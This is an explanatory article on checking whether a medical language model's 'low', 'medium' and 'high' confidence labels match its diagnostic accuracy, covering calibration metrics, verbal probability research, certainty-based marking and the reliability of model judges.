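# Testing whether a medical language model's "low", "medium" and "high" confidence matches its accuracy

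## What it means for stated confidence to match accuracy

Some medical language models, which answer clinical questions or propose diagnoses, label each answer "low", "medium" or "high" to indicate how likely it is to be right. A single case can't settle whether a label was justified. Suppose a model reads the notes of a patient with sudden breathlessness and a swollen calf, and returns "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) with "high" confidence. If a scan finds the clot, the diagnosis was right, but a model that labelled every answer "high" would have done just as well on this patient. If the scan finds no clot, the label could still be justified, because if "high" means being right nine times in ten, one "high" answer in ten should be wrong.

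If 180 of a model's 200 "high" answers are right, a doctor can expect the next "high" answer about a similar patient to have about a 90% chance of being right. The accuracy of the "low" answers matters just as much, because if 90% of those were also right, the labels "low" and "high" wouldn't help the doctor tell which answers were more likely to be right.

A confidence qualifier is the "low", "medium" or "high" that a model attaches to its answer to indicate how sure it is. In *From Answers to Arguments*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) added this qualifier to a diagnostic model's output as a field that allows only those three values, and checked it on 50 cases with five answers to each.

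### Other signals of confidence

A qualifier is one of several measures of a language model's confidence, and a good result for one measure does not apply to the others. The most similar measure is a stated number, such as "85%", which the model writes where the qualifier would go. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses the term "verbalized probability" for both.

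A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, though these probabilities don't appear in the text. Averaging them over an answer gives a score, but Lin and colleagues point out that this score reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as about the claim. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, so a model that assigns all its probability to that diagnosis may still split it between the two phrases, giving each only a moderate probability.

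Agreement between repeated answers is another measure of confidence. Someone asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and counts how many answers match. If four out of five match, the confidence is 0.8. A model that makes the same mistake all five times gets a confidence of 1. The check by Zhan and colleagues also used five answers per case, but it took the confidence from the qualifier in each answer rather than from how many answers matched.

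Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 methods on three medical datasets: ten based on token probabilities, thirteen on agreement and four on asking the model about its own answer. No kind of method was best on all three datasets. Some of the methods that ask the model did better than the rest on synthetic patients and real doctor–patient dialogues, but markedly worse on questions from medical licensing exams. Sixteen of the 27 methods work only with open models because they need access to the model's internal workings. A confidence word in the model's output needs no such access, and a doctor can read it without further calculation.

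### Calibration and discrimination

Two different properties hide in the phrase "confidence matches accuracy". Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of right answers. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, give the example of a radiologist who puts the probability of pneumonia at 30% for a group of patients: if the radiologist is calibrated, 30% of that group have pneumonia. For a model's confidence in its own answers, the condition is

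P(answer is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every value *p* that the model uses.

Discrimination is the tendency of right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. It depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so a model can discriminate well even if its stated confidence is far from its accuracy.

The table shows two invented models that answer the same 100 questions and each get 60 right. A bin is all the answers with the same stated confidence, and bin accuracy is the proportion of them that are right.

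| Invented model | Stated confidence | Answers in bin | Right answers | Bin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| B | 99% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| B | 90% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

Model A has perfect calibration but no discrimination. It gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so a doctor with time to double-check only half the answers can't use its confidence to choose which ones. Model B is badly overconfident, especially in its lower-confidence bin, where it states 90% confidence and is right 30% of the time. Yet a doctor who rechecked only that bin would catch 35 of the model's 40 mistakes.

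(Perfect calibration without discrimination is possible only in the way Model A manages it, with a single level of confidence. Once a model uses two levels and both are accurate, right answers must be more common at the higher one.)

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives a weak example of Model B's pattern. In one group of patient descriptions, where signs of Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, the model tested got four of nine answers right. Its mean confidence was 76% on the right answers and 70% on the wrong ones. Confidence was higher on the right answers, as it should be, but both means were far above the model's 44% accuracy, and with only nine answers the six-point gap could easily be luck. In most of the other conditions, the model was miscalibrated in the opposite direction. It got every answer right but was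 underconfident, with mean confidence typically between 75% and 85%.

### Three measures

Researchers usually put numbers on these properties with three measures. The first is the expected calibration error, or ECE, here in the form that Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, used for image and text classifiers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N the total number of answers, accₖ the accuracy in the bin and confₖ the mean stated confidence in the bin. The ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For Model B it is half of 0.09 plus half of 0.60, or 0.345. The vertical bars discard the sign of each gap, so readers cannot tell from the ECE alone whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

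The second is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)² over all answers, where pᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, but perfect calibration alone does not bring the score to zero. Lin and colleagues note that it also depends on sharpness, meaning how far the stated probabilities move away from the average towards 0 or 1. Model A is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24 because its stated confidence is always 60%.

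The third is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a way of plotting it, and the quantity itself is simpler than it sounds:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence than wrong answer) + ½ × P(the two tie)

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

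| Invented model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.345 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| B, with 90% and 30% in place of 99% and 90% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The last row keeps Model B's answers but replaces their confidence labels. Calibration becomes perfect and the Brier score falls by more than half, while AUROC stays the same because the answers' order by confidence has not changed. Model A cannot be repaired this way because it has only one label, and changing the number on that label would still not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Users can often correct poor calibration from past results, but missing discrimination has to come from the model or some other signal.

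The same trade-off appears in MedGemma, a medical model that reads images as well as text. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting stated confidence from it. On one set of image questions, a prompting method called SteerConf reached an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.693. The version the team trained had a much worse ECE (0.184) but a much better AUROC (0.926). They attribute the difference to compression, meaning that SteerConf's confidence values cluster near the average accuracy, as Model A's do. This keeps the ECE low but makes right and wrong answers hard to tell apart. The trained version had a better Brier score (0.111 against 0.196), but it also answered more questions correctly, which may account for part of the gap.

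Calibration like Model A's is also fragile. On a harder set of questions, where MedGemma was right less than a quarter of the time, SteerConf's ECE rose to 0.487. The trained version's ECE stayed at 0.184, but its confidence no longer discriminated between right and wrong answers. Every method that Senoglu and colleagues tried on that set had an AUROC close to 0.5.

### Why a bare word has no calibration

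If Model B wrote "high" instead of 99% and "low" instead of 90%, its AUROC would still be 0.81, because AUROC depends only on the order of the labels, and "high" ranks above "low". The ECE and the Brier score can't be calculated from these labels alone, because both formulas need a number for the stated confidence.

A confidence word can have discrimination on its own, but it has no calibration, good or bad, until someone says what rate of right answers it stands for. If a hospital decides that "high" stands for 90% right answers and "low" for 30%, the ECE is 0. If another hospital keeps "high" at 90% but takes "low" to stand for 60%, the ECE is 0.15 for the same answers. Wang and colleagues criticise the usual fix of assigning each phrase one fixed probability, because people use "high confidence" for a range, perhaps 80% to 100%, and differ over where that range lies. Their own method treats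 each phrase as a spread of probabilities.

Zhan and colleagues describe accuracy that rises from "low" to "medium" to "high" as improved calibration. Strictly speaking, this is discrimination, because their output format doesn't assign an expected accuracy to any of the three words.

### Where the qualifier comes from

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "qualifier" in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) for a word such as "necessarily", "probably" or "presumably" that marks the strength of the step from facts to conclusion. He objected to the habit of laying out every argument as two premises and a conclusion. He argued that the step can be stronger or weaker, and that a careful arguer may need to say how strong it is.

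Verheij (2009) describes Toulmin's best-known example in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. Harry was born in Bermuda (the data). A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject (the warrant, which justifies the step from the data to the claim), and statutes on nationality support that rule (the backing). So, presumably (the qualifier), Harry is a British subject (the claim), unless, say, both his parents were aliens (the rebuttal). Zhan and colleagues applied the six parts to diagnosis. The patient's findings became the data, the final diagnosis became the claim, and the qualifier became an assessment of certainty that includes the word "low", "medium" or "high".

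For Toulmin, a qualifier such as "probably" expresses how strongly the data support the claim, which a critic could assess by examining that one argument. In a calibration test, the word is instead a forecast of how often such claims turn out to be right. A sound argument from thin evidence may justify the word "probably" and still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

In 2022 Lin and colleagues applied the forecasting view to language models by training GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic problems. They knew of no earlier model that had learned to do this with good calibration. The training data held about 10,000 questions with GPT-3's answers, and the confidence label on each was the rate at which GPT-3 got that type of question right. On new questions that each had several correct answers, the stated confidence had a better Brier score than a baseline that, like Model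 A, always gave the same confidence (0.22 against 0.34). On multiplication and division problems, it did no better than the baseline (0.155 against 0.153).

Those scores are for stated numbers, but words performed about as well. The team had assigned each word a number in advance by dividing the probability scale into five equal slices, matching a word to each, and reading the word as the midpoint of its slice, so "medium" meant 0.5. They also tried labels with no inherent order, "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", and these worked very slightly better than the scale from "lowest" to "highest". In that experiment, the labels got their rates from the training data rather than from their English meaning.

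### The test, step by step

1. Elicit the word. The model answers every case in the set and attaches exactly one of the three qualifiers to each answer.
2. Judge the answer. A person or a program compares each diagnosis with the reference diagnosis, preferably without seeing the qualifier, and records whether it is right.
3. Group the answers by qualifier, which gives three bins.
4. Compute the accuracy of each bin and its share of all answers, and count the wrong answers that carried "high". If someone has fixed a rate for each word, compute the gap between that rate and the bin accuracy as well.
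5. Attach uncertainty to every figure. Nine right answers out of ten look like 90%, but they fit a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and the range is wider still if several of the ten are repeated answers about the same patient.

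## How the model is made to state a confidence word, and what the word means

A language model attaches a confidence word to its answer because someone has asked for one in the prompt or trained the model to supply one. The method they use determines which words can appear, where they appear in the output and how many answers have no confidence word. It therefore affects which answers fall into the "low", "medium" and "high" groups, even before anyone checks the diagnoses.

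### Asking for the word

The loosest request lets the model choose the wording. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, told seven language models to answer each question and add one "epistemic marker", a phrase such as "fairly certain" that expresses how sure the speaker is. Because the phrases weren't fixed in advance, the team then had each model pick the phrase out of its own answer, and used GPT-4o-mini where that failed.

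Wang and colleagues listed twelve expressions in the prompt, from "Impossible" to "Definitely", and asked the model to choose one. The list came from GPT-4o. They tried lists of several lengths and argue that too few expressions make the levels coarse, while too many are distracting and hard to choose between.

Zhan and colleagues allowed their model only three confidence words. The model returns JSON, a text format that splits the output into named fields a program can read. There are six fields, one for each part of Toulmin's scheme. The qualifier field has three entries: a confidence word, a list of uncertainties and a list of missing information. The schema gives the confidence entry as "low|medium|high", where the bars mean "or". A program can therefore read the word directly, and nobody has to decide whether "fairly certain" and "quite confident" belong in the same bin. But three levels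 are coarse, so a model that is 55% sure of one diagnosis and 75% sure of another may have to write "medium" for both.

### Before or after the diagnosis

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the confidence word comes after the diagnosis, the model can take into account the diagnosis it has written. If the word comes first, it describes a diagnosis that isn't yet in the text, and it may influence which diagnosis follows. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both asked for the answer first. Zhan's schema puts the qualifier in the fifth field and the final diagnosis in the sixth, so the model states its confidence first.

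The order of the fields matters less than it might, because an earlier field already ranks three to five candidate diagnoses, and the confidence word can usually refer to the top one. The word is harder to interpret when the final diagnosis isn't the top candidate. The model must then explain the change in its list of uncertainties, but that list comes after the confidence word, and it's unclear whether a "high" applies to the old candidate or the new one. Zhan and colleagues report no comparison of the two orders. A proper comparison would require retraining the model, since it learned the fields in this order.

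### Answers without a usable word

Some answers lack a usable confidence word. The model may leave the field empty, write "moderate" or "medium-high", or produce JSON that a program can't read. An answer cut off by a length limit loses whatever comes last, which in Zhan's schema can include both the confidence word and the diagnosis.

Dropping answers that have no usable confidence word is the easiest option but usually a bad one, because they may be more common on hard cases. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and ten of the 100 have no usable word. If only one of those ten is right, dropping them raises the measured accuracy from 60% to 66% (59 of 90) with no improvement in the model. Asking again until the output is valid can also change the measured accuracy, since the new answer may contain a different diagnosis. Liu and colleagues kept such answers and treated those with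 no marker as a separate group with its own accuracy. The team can handle near misses with a simple rule, such as counting "moderate" as "medium", as long as it sets the rule before seeing which answers are right.

Zhan and colleagues tested each model on 50 cases, with five answers to each case (the 50-case check). Each model's three confidence bins add up to exactly 250 answers, so every answer they counted had one of the three words. They mention no failed or repeated outputs. A format check on the training examples probably helped. For another model in the same paper, trained by reinforcement learning, they set the reward for unreadable output to zero and subtracted a further 0.1.

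### No rate behind the word

Zhan's schema doesn't link "low", "medium" or "high" to a rate of correct answers, and the instructions include a request for "calibrated confidence" but no definitions of the words.

Training could have linked the confidence word to the model's accuracy, as it did for GPT-3, whose confidence labels Lin and colleagues computed from its own accuracy. Zhan and colleagues instead had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, write several candidate qualifiers for each training case. A language-model judge scored each candidate from 1 to 5, and the best-scoring one went into the training example. That single score covered whether the output "appropriately" calibrated confidence, uncertainty and missing information, so a candidate with an excellent list of missing tests could win despite a badly chosen confidence word.

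The judge's prompt also includes the standard diagnosis, so the judge can mark down a "high" that accompanies a wrong diagnosis. This may have made the confidence words match accuracy more closely. But the judge scored the examples one at a time, and Zhan and colleagues do not describe counting how often the "high" examples were right and adjusting the words to fit.

Learning the words by imitation has a further problem. The training examples carry DeepSeek-R1's confidence, but the model in the 50-case check was Qwen2.5-3B, which has only about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). DeepSeek-R1 may be accurate enough to justify "high" on cases that the small model often gets wrong. The small model can learn to write "high" on such cases without learning enough medicine to justify it.

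### One number for each word

The simplest way to give the words a meaning is to assign each one a probability. If three words divide the probability scale equally, as five did in Lin and colleagues' paper, the midpoints are about 17% for "low", 50% for "medium" and 83% for "high". A tester can then compute the expected calibration error (ECE). But the ECE is meaningful to a doctor only if the doctor reads the words the same way, and surveys since the 1980s suggest that individual doctors often don't.

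*How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986) reports a survey conducted over a computer network based at Massachusetts General Hospital. Physicians, medical students and other professionals assigned percentages to 12 expressions for the chance that a patient had a given symptom. The medians were almost the same in all three groups. *Words or Numbers?* (1989) reports how 56 general practitioners rated 23 words and phrases for the chance that a medicine would cause a headache. The medians ranged from 0% for "never" to 95% for "certain", with "reasonable chance" at 50%. Several matched the medians from earlier studies of medical professionals.

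The general practitioners' individual ratings varied widely around those medians, even after the researchers excluded four doctors who rated "certain" below 10% and "never" above 90%, presumably because they had misread the instructions. Wang and colleagues give figures for the word "Possibly" from a survey of 142 radiologists: 4.9% chose 0–5%, 17.6% chose 10–25%, 16.9% chose 25–75% and one radiologist (0.7%) chose 75–90%. These answers come from only two-fifths of the respondents, but they span most of the scale. A number based on the median would therefore mislead many individual doctors, even if it suited the group as a whole.

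Doctors still use words to express probability. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, cites a survey in which only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests with patients.

Printing a numerical range beside a confidence word makes readers more likely to interpret the word as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Verbal probabilities* with 924 participants and the US intelligence agencies' official probability scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Participants' interpretations agreed with the scale 66% of the time on average when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase, compared with 32% when they saw no guidelines. A medical model could likewise print "high (80–100%)". This would make the intended meaning clear, but someone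 would still have to check that 80–100% of the model's "high" answers are correct.

### A spread of probabilities for each word

Wang and colleagues include the disagreement in the measurement by representing each phrase as a probability distribution from 0 to 1. They usually use a beta distribution, which can take many shapes over that range. "Maybe", for example, could be a hump centred on 0.5. For the radiologists' vocabulary, they fitted the distributions to the survey responses.

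An answer then counts towards many levels of confidence at once. If fᵢ(s) is the height at level s of the curve for the phrase on answer i, and yᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the estimated accuracy at level s is

r(s) = Σᵢ fᵢ(s) yᵢ / Σᵢ fᵢ(s)

and the calibration error is the average distance between r(s) and s:

ECE = ∫ |r(s) − s| f(s) ds

where f is the average of all the curves. If every phrase stands for a single number, this reduces to the ordinary ECE.

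The spread changes the ECE even when the model's accuracy equals the middle of the range. Suppose a model marks all its answers "high" and 90% of them are right. The ECE is 0 if "high" is fixed at 90%, but 0.05 if "high" is spread evenly over 80–100%, because r(s) is 0.9 across the whole range and the average distance between 0.9 and a point in the range is 0.05. With the spread, the ECE depends on how vague the word is as well as on how often the model is right, so it is hard to compare with an ECE computed from fixed numbers.

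The method works on real clinical language. Wang and colleagues collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports made within 12 hours of each other, and treated the more detailed CT report as the truth. Conditions that radiologists described with low-certainty words, such as "Possibly", were present more often than the words implied, while those described with high-certainty words, such as "Likely", were present less often. The pattern varied with the condition and the radiologist. Radiologists tended to be underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about infection.

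The team used these results to compute which words the radiologists should swap. For oedema (fluid in the lung), they advised replacing many uses of "Present" and "Likely" with "May". The same method could change some of a model's "high" labels to "medium". Because it uses only the word, it can estimate what share of the "high" answers to relabel, but it can't identify which ones are wrong.

### Thresholds set by marks

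Medical teachers in London have given "low", "mid" and "high" exact meanings since 1994, when University College London (UCL) introduced the marking scheme that Gardner-Medwin describes in *Confidence-Based Marking*. The scheme was later renamed certainty-based marking. Students choose one of the three levels for each answer. A right answer earns 1 mark at low, 2 at mid or 3 at high, and a wrong answer loses 0, 2 or 6.

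Let p be the student's estimate of the chance the answer is right. The expected mark at each level is the mark for a right answer times p, plus the mark for a wrong answer times (1 − p). At "high", this is 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6.

| Level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | p = 50% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | p | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Mid | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
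| High | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

A student who wants the most marks should choose "mid" over "low" when 4p − 2 exceeds p, which happens above p = 2/3, and "high" over "mid" when 9p − 6 exceeds 4p − 2, which happens above p = 4/5. Gardner-Medwin gives these thresholds as 67% and 80%. "High" therefore means "more than 80% likely to be right", and a student who uses it when less sure than that scores less on average than with a lower confidence level.

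Gardner-Medwin kept words such as "certain" and "very sure" off the scale because people understand them differently. The marks define the levels, so the labels could just as well be numbers. *Using certainty-based marking*, the guide to the same scheme on the online course platform Moodle, also objects to words like "sure". But its table describes the levels as "Unsure", "Mid" and "Quite sure", alongside the probability ranges.

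This works only if the penalties are right. Another scheme that Gardner-Medwin discusses gave the same rewards but took off 1, 2 and 3 marks for wrong answers. The expected mark at level k is then k(2p − 1). When p is above 50%, this is largest at "high". When p is below 50%, it is negative at every level and a student does best to leave the question blank, so the lower two levels are never the best choice. Students who followed their teachers' advice and used them when unsure would score worse than students who always claimed to be confident.

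With the UCL marks, students learned to use the levels well. Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, examined 17 medical exams, each with 250–300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. Most students' accuracy at each level was in the right range. To compensate the others, Gardner-Medwin rescored their answers at the level that matched their accuracy. The rescoring changed the score by more than 2% on 18% of papers because of underconfidence, and on only 3.1% because of overconfidence. The students had practised beforehand and received detailed feedback, which in the practice exercises included their percentage of right answers at each level. A calibration test computes the same breakdown for a model.

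The marks would affect a language model's choice of confidence word only if they were used as a reward in training. None of the training that Zhan and colleagues describe works this way. Their reinforcement-learning reward was 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence word. Using the UCL marks as the reward instead would encourage the model to say "high" only for answers with a more than 80% chance of being right. It would also give the test a standard fixed in advance, since an accuracy clearly below 80% in the "high" bin would show overconfidence.

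The thresholds would probably need to be lower for diagnosis. A student can always get 50% on true/false questions by guessing, so thresholds of 67% and 80% divide the remaining range fairly evenly. A model that diagnoses difficult cases may get only about a third of them right, and with those thresholds it might have to mark nearly everything "low". For questions with more than two options, Gardner-Medwin tried penalties of 0, 1 and 4, which by the same calculation lower the thresholds to 50% and 75%. But in more than 10,000 answers from people new to the method, Gardner-Medwin found that the choice of level fitted the original thresholds better than the lower ones.

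### Whether a word keeps its accuracy on new questions

Someone who already has a set of marked answers can measure the accuracy of the answers given with each confidence word instead of defining the words. Liu and colleagues did this for seven models and seven datasets, including MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They computed the accuracy of answers given with each phrase on one part of a dataset, then used that figure as the phrase's stated confidence on new questions.

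The calibration error averaged 8.2 percentage points across the seven models when the new questions came from the same dataset as the earlier marked answers, and 17.7 points when they came from a different one. The same-dataset error on MedMCQA was 6.3 points, the lowest of the five datasets with a listed figure. Asking the models for a number between 0 and 100, which requires no marked answers, gave an error of 16.6 points. For six of the seven models, a phrase's accuracy on another dataset predicted accuracy less well than the model's own number did.

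Much of the shift followed the difficulty of the questions. On each dataset, the accuracy of answers given with a particular phrase had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy, so "fairly certain" answers tended to be right less often on harder questions. A hospital that measures the accuracy of a model's "high" answers on exam questions should expect that accuracy to be lower on difficult referrals.

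A drop like that does more harm when the phrases also change order, so that the more confident ones are no longer right more often, and this happened often. Liu and colleagues ranked the phrases by accuracy on each dataset and compared the rankings. The average score was 0.21, where 1 means the same order everywhere and 0 means no relation. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached only 0.37. The average was still 0.21 among phrases that appeared at least 100 times, so rare phrases weren't the cause. More accurate models used the phrases more consistently, and all seven models tested are now well behind the best available, so current models may do better.

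Accuracy may also rise more consistently from "low" to "medium" to "high" than across phrases that a model generates freely, because "low" and "high" are much further apart in meaning than phrases like "fairly certain" and "quite confident". Liu and colleagues didn't test a fixed list, so this remains a guess, and a team can check it only by repeating the three-bin test on each new kind of case.

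### Words, refusals and numbers

The form of the request can change how confident a model appears, even when the question stays the same. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, 450 short logic stories. In a typical story, a stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case. If the story rules out the white and black cases, the stamp must be in the yellow one. If it rules out only the black case, the stamp might be in the yellow one. In 300 of the stories, the evidence left the answer open, so a confident answer was a mistake.

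The team asked the model to express uncertainty in three formats. In the verbal format, the model could continue a sentence that began "The stamp" with "is" or "might be". In the abstention format, it could answer "I don't know". In the numeric format, it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as certain. Qwen3-4B wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the open stories in the verbal format, 27% in the abstention format and 80% in the numeric format.

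The verbal and numeric formats differed in more than the choice between words and digits, so comparing them does not establish that words are safer than numbers. The model had to give its numeric score without first writing an answer, whereas in the verbal format the uncertainty was part of the answer. The team also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and they cite evidence that such reasoning and larger models both reduce overconfidence.

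A second experiment suggests that the formats don't all depend equally on the same internal signal. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 features (patterns of activity inside the network) that pushed the model towards words like "might", and strengthened them while the model answered. This corrected 32 of 34 confident mistakes in the verbal format and 30 of 82 in the abstention format, but only one of 241 in the numeric format.

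The "low", "medium" and "high" in Zhan's schema don't fit neatly into any of these formats, because they are words but have a separate field, as a score would. The 14% for "might be" is therefore weak evidence about them. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is closer to Zhan's schema, because their models also gave the confidence phrase separately from the answer. They tested three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions. In all six comparisons, phrases had a lower ECE than stated probabilities. GPT-4o's ECE on the science questions was 0.07 with phrases and 0.18 with probabilities, and on the misconception questions it was 0.22 and 0.52. To compute an ECE for the phrases, the team converted them to numbers using meanings supplied by GPT-4o. When they instead took the phrases and their meanings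 from a survey of people, all three models were worse calibrated.

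## How each answer is judged right or wrong

The accuracy of each confidence bin depends on the confidence word the model gives with each answer and on whether the diagnosis is judged correct. A wrong verdict distorts the result as much as a badly chosen confidence word does. For example, if a model answers "STEMI" with "high" confidence and the reference diagnosis is "acute ST-elevation myocardial infarction", a program that looks for identical text marks the answer wrong and counts it against the "high" bin, even though both names mean the same kind of heart attack.

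### Answer keys and free text

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. In *MedGuideX* (2026), for example, a fixed program extracts the letter the model chose and compares it with the answer key. But real medical cases don't include a list of options, and with four options a model that guesses at random still gets about a quarter right.

Free-text diagnoses are much harder to mark. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, tested models on emergency visits for chest pain, where the main discharge diagnoses had 3,389 different labels even after the team merged spelling variants. Counting the words an answer shared with the reference diagnosis didn't work well. An abbreviation shares no words with its full form, so it scored zero even when a physician gave it full marks. Another answer missed a pulmonary embolism but listed the patient's other conditions, and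 the physician gave it the lowest score even though it contained 75% of the words in the reference.

Testers often use a judge, a second language model that compares the answer with the reference diagnosis. They still have to decide how closely the two must match for the answer to count as correct. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counted as correct. A 4 means that the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong, so treatment would stay largely the same. A 3 means that the diagnosis has a major error, such as the wrong cause or site, that would change the tests or the outlook.

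### Accuracy as an average grade

Zhan and colleagues also use a score from 1 to 5, but without a cut-off. Their judge gives 5 for an exact match, 4 for a near-synonym or variant, 3 for a partially correct diagnosis, 2 for a mostly incorrect one and 1 for an incorrect one. If Sᵢ is the score of answer i and N is the number of answers, then

accuracy = (100 / N) × Σᵢ (Sᵢ − 1) / 4

An exact match earns full credit, a near-synonym 75%, a partially correct diagnosis 50%, a mostly incorrect one 25% and a wrong one nothing. A model that always names the right disease in slightly different words could therefore have an accuracy of only 75%. An accuracy of 50% could mean that half the diagnoses are exact and half are wrong, or that every one is partially correct. *MedEvoEval* (2026) grades diagnoses in the same five steps but also reports a strict accuracy that counts only the top grade.

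Zhan and colleagues use cases from *MedCaseReasoning*, a dataset that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built from published case reports. Under the dataset's own protocol, the judge counts synonyms and abbreviations as correct. Qwen2.5-7B, without further training, got 17.4% right on its first attempt under that protocol, while Zhan and colleagues report 22.4% for the same model. Partial credit may explain some of the difference, but the two teams also used different judge models and sampling settings.

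The reference diagnoses aren't perfect either. Four physicians reviewed 100 of the dataset's cases and found that 92% of the final diagnoses were faithful to the original article and reasonable to infer from the details given. In the other 8%, a model could reason well and still fail to match the reference.

### A whole-number check

The 50-case check compares two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one trained on the six output fields in three stages and the other on all six at once. For the staged version, Zhan and colleagues report 82.2% accuracy on 43 "high" answers. This figure cannot be a plain count of right answers divided by 43, because 35 right answers would give 81.4% and 36 would give 83.7%.

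Of the six bin accuracies in the check, three for each version, five don't match any whole number of right answers. The exception is 43.8% of 96 answers, which matches 42 right answers. The accuracies therefore can't all come from counting right answers, and graded scoring is the likely explanation.

Even graded scoring doesn't fit exactly. According to the published procedure, each answer's final score is a whole number from 1 to 5, so the credits in a bin should add up to a multiple of 0.25. A total of 35.25 gives 82.0% and the next possible total, 35.5, gives 82.6%, so no percentage between them is possible. Averaging three judges' scores without rounding would fit all six figures, but the steps between possible totals would then be so small that most percentages would fit.

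When answers receive graded scores, a cut-off is needed to decide which ones are "incorrect". Zhan and colleagues don't give one, although their Overconfidence Error counts incorrect answers marked "high". If the "high" bin held 12 exact matches and 31 near-synonyms, its accuracy would be 82.0%, and every answer would name the right disease. If it held 35 exact matches and eight completely wrong diagnoses, its accuracy would be almost the same, at 81.4%. The Overconfidence Error would be zero in the first case but not in the second.

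### Three copies of one judge

Each score in Zhan and colleagues' paper combines the scores from three judges, all copies of Qwen2.5-32B. They run at temperature 0, so they always pick the most probable next token. The final score is the rounded average of their three scores, or the middle score if the highest and lowest differ by at least three points.

Three copies of one model, run with the same prompt at temperature 0, should almost always give the same score, although small numerical differences in the computation may occasionally change it. The three scores are therefore not independent. Zhan and colleagues describe the use of three copies mainly as fault tolerance, because the other two can still supply a score if one produces unreadable output.

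Judging with three different models might not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language-model judges repeated 82 of 83 errors that one judging model had made with confidence. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging can't remove an error that the judges share.

The judge also belongs to the same model family as the model under test, so the two may make the same mistakes. The reference diagnosis in the judge's prompt should limit the harm. The results on the full test set of 897 cases also show no obvious bias towards Qwen, since the 3B Qwen and Llama models scored 28.95% and 28.90% with staged training. In the 50-case check, both versions come from the same Qwen model and were trained on the same final examples, so a family bias would probably raise both scores.

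### The comparison with clinicians

Zhan and colleagues also had three board-certified clinicians rate outputs for 50 randomly chosen test cases on the same 1–5 scale, without knowing which method had produced each output. The staged-training model's diagnostic accuracy was 53.3% by the clinicians' ratings, compared with about 29% to 33% for such models by the automatic judge's ratings on the full test set.

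The two figures come from different samples, and the paper doesn't state the size of the model that the clinicians rated. But chance differences between the samples are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the true mean were about 30%, the average over 50 random cases would typically be within about seven points of it, and the gap is at least 20 points. The judge was probably stricter than the clinicians, but confirming this would require comparing their scores for the same outputs.

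The paper gives two measures of agreement, but neither establishes how well the judge marks diagnoses. The first is an intraclass correlation of 0.63 between the clinicians, where 1 would mean that all the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the outputs. This figure is the reliability of three raters' average rating, and by the standard conversion, a single clinician's reliability would be about 0.36.

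The second is a rank correlation of 0.74 between the clinicians and the judge on the TrustScore, which averages the five parts of the argument and excludes the final diagnosis. A rank correlation also can't show whether the judge is stricter than the clinicians, since a judge that always scored one point lower would still rank the outputs in the same order. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which here would mean a separate figure for the diagnosis score.

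### How judge errors flatten the bins

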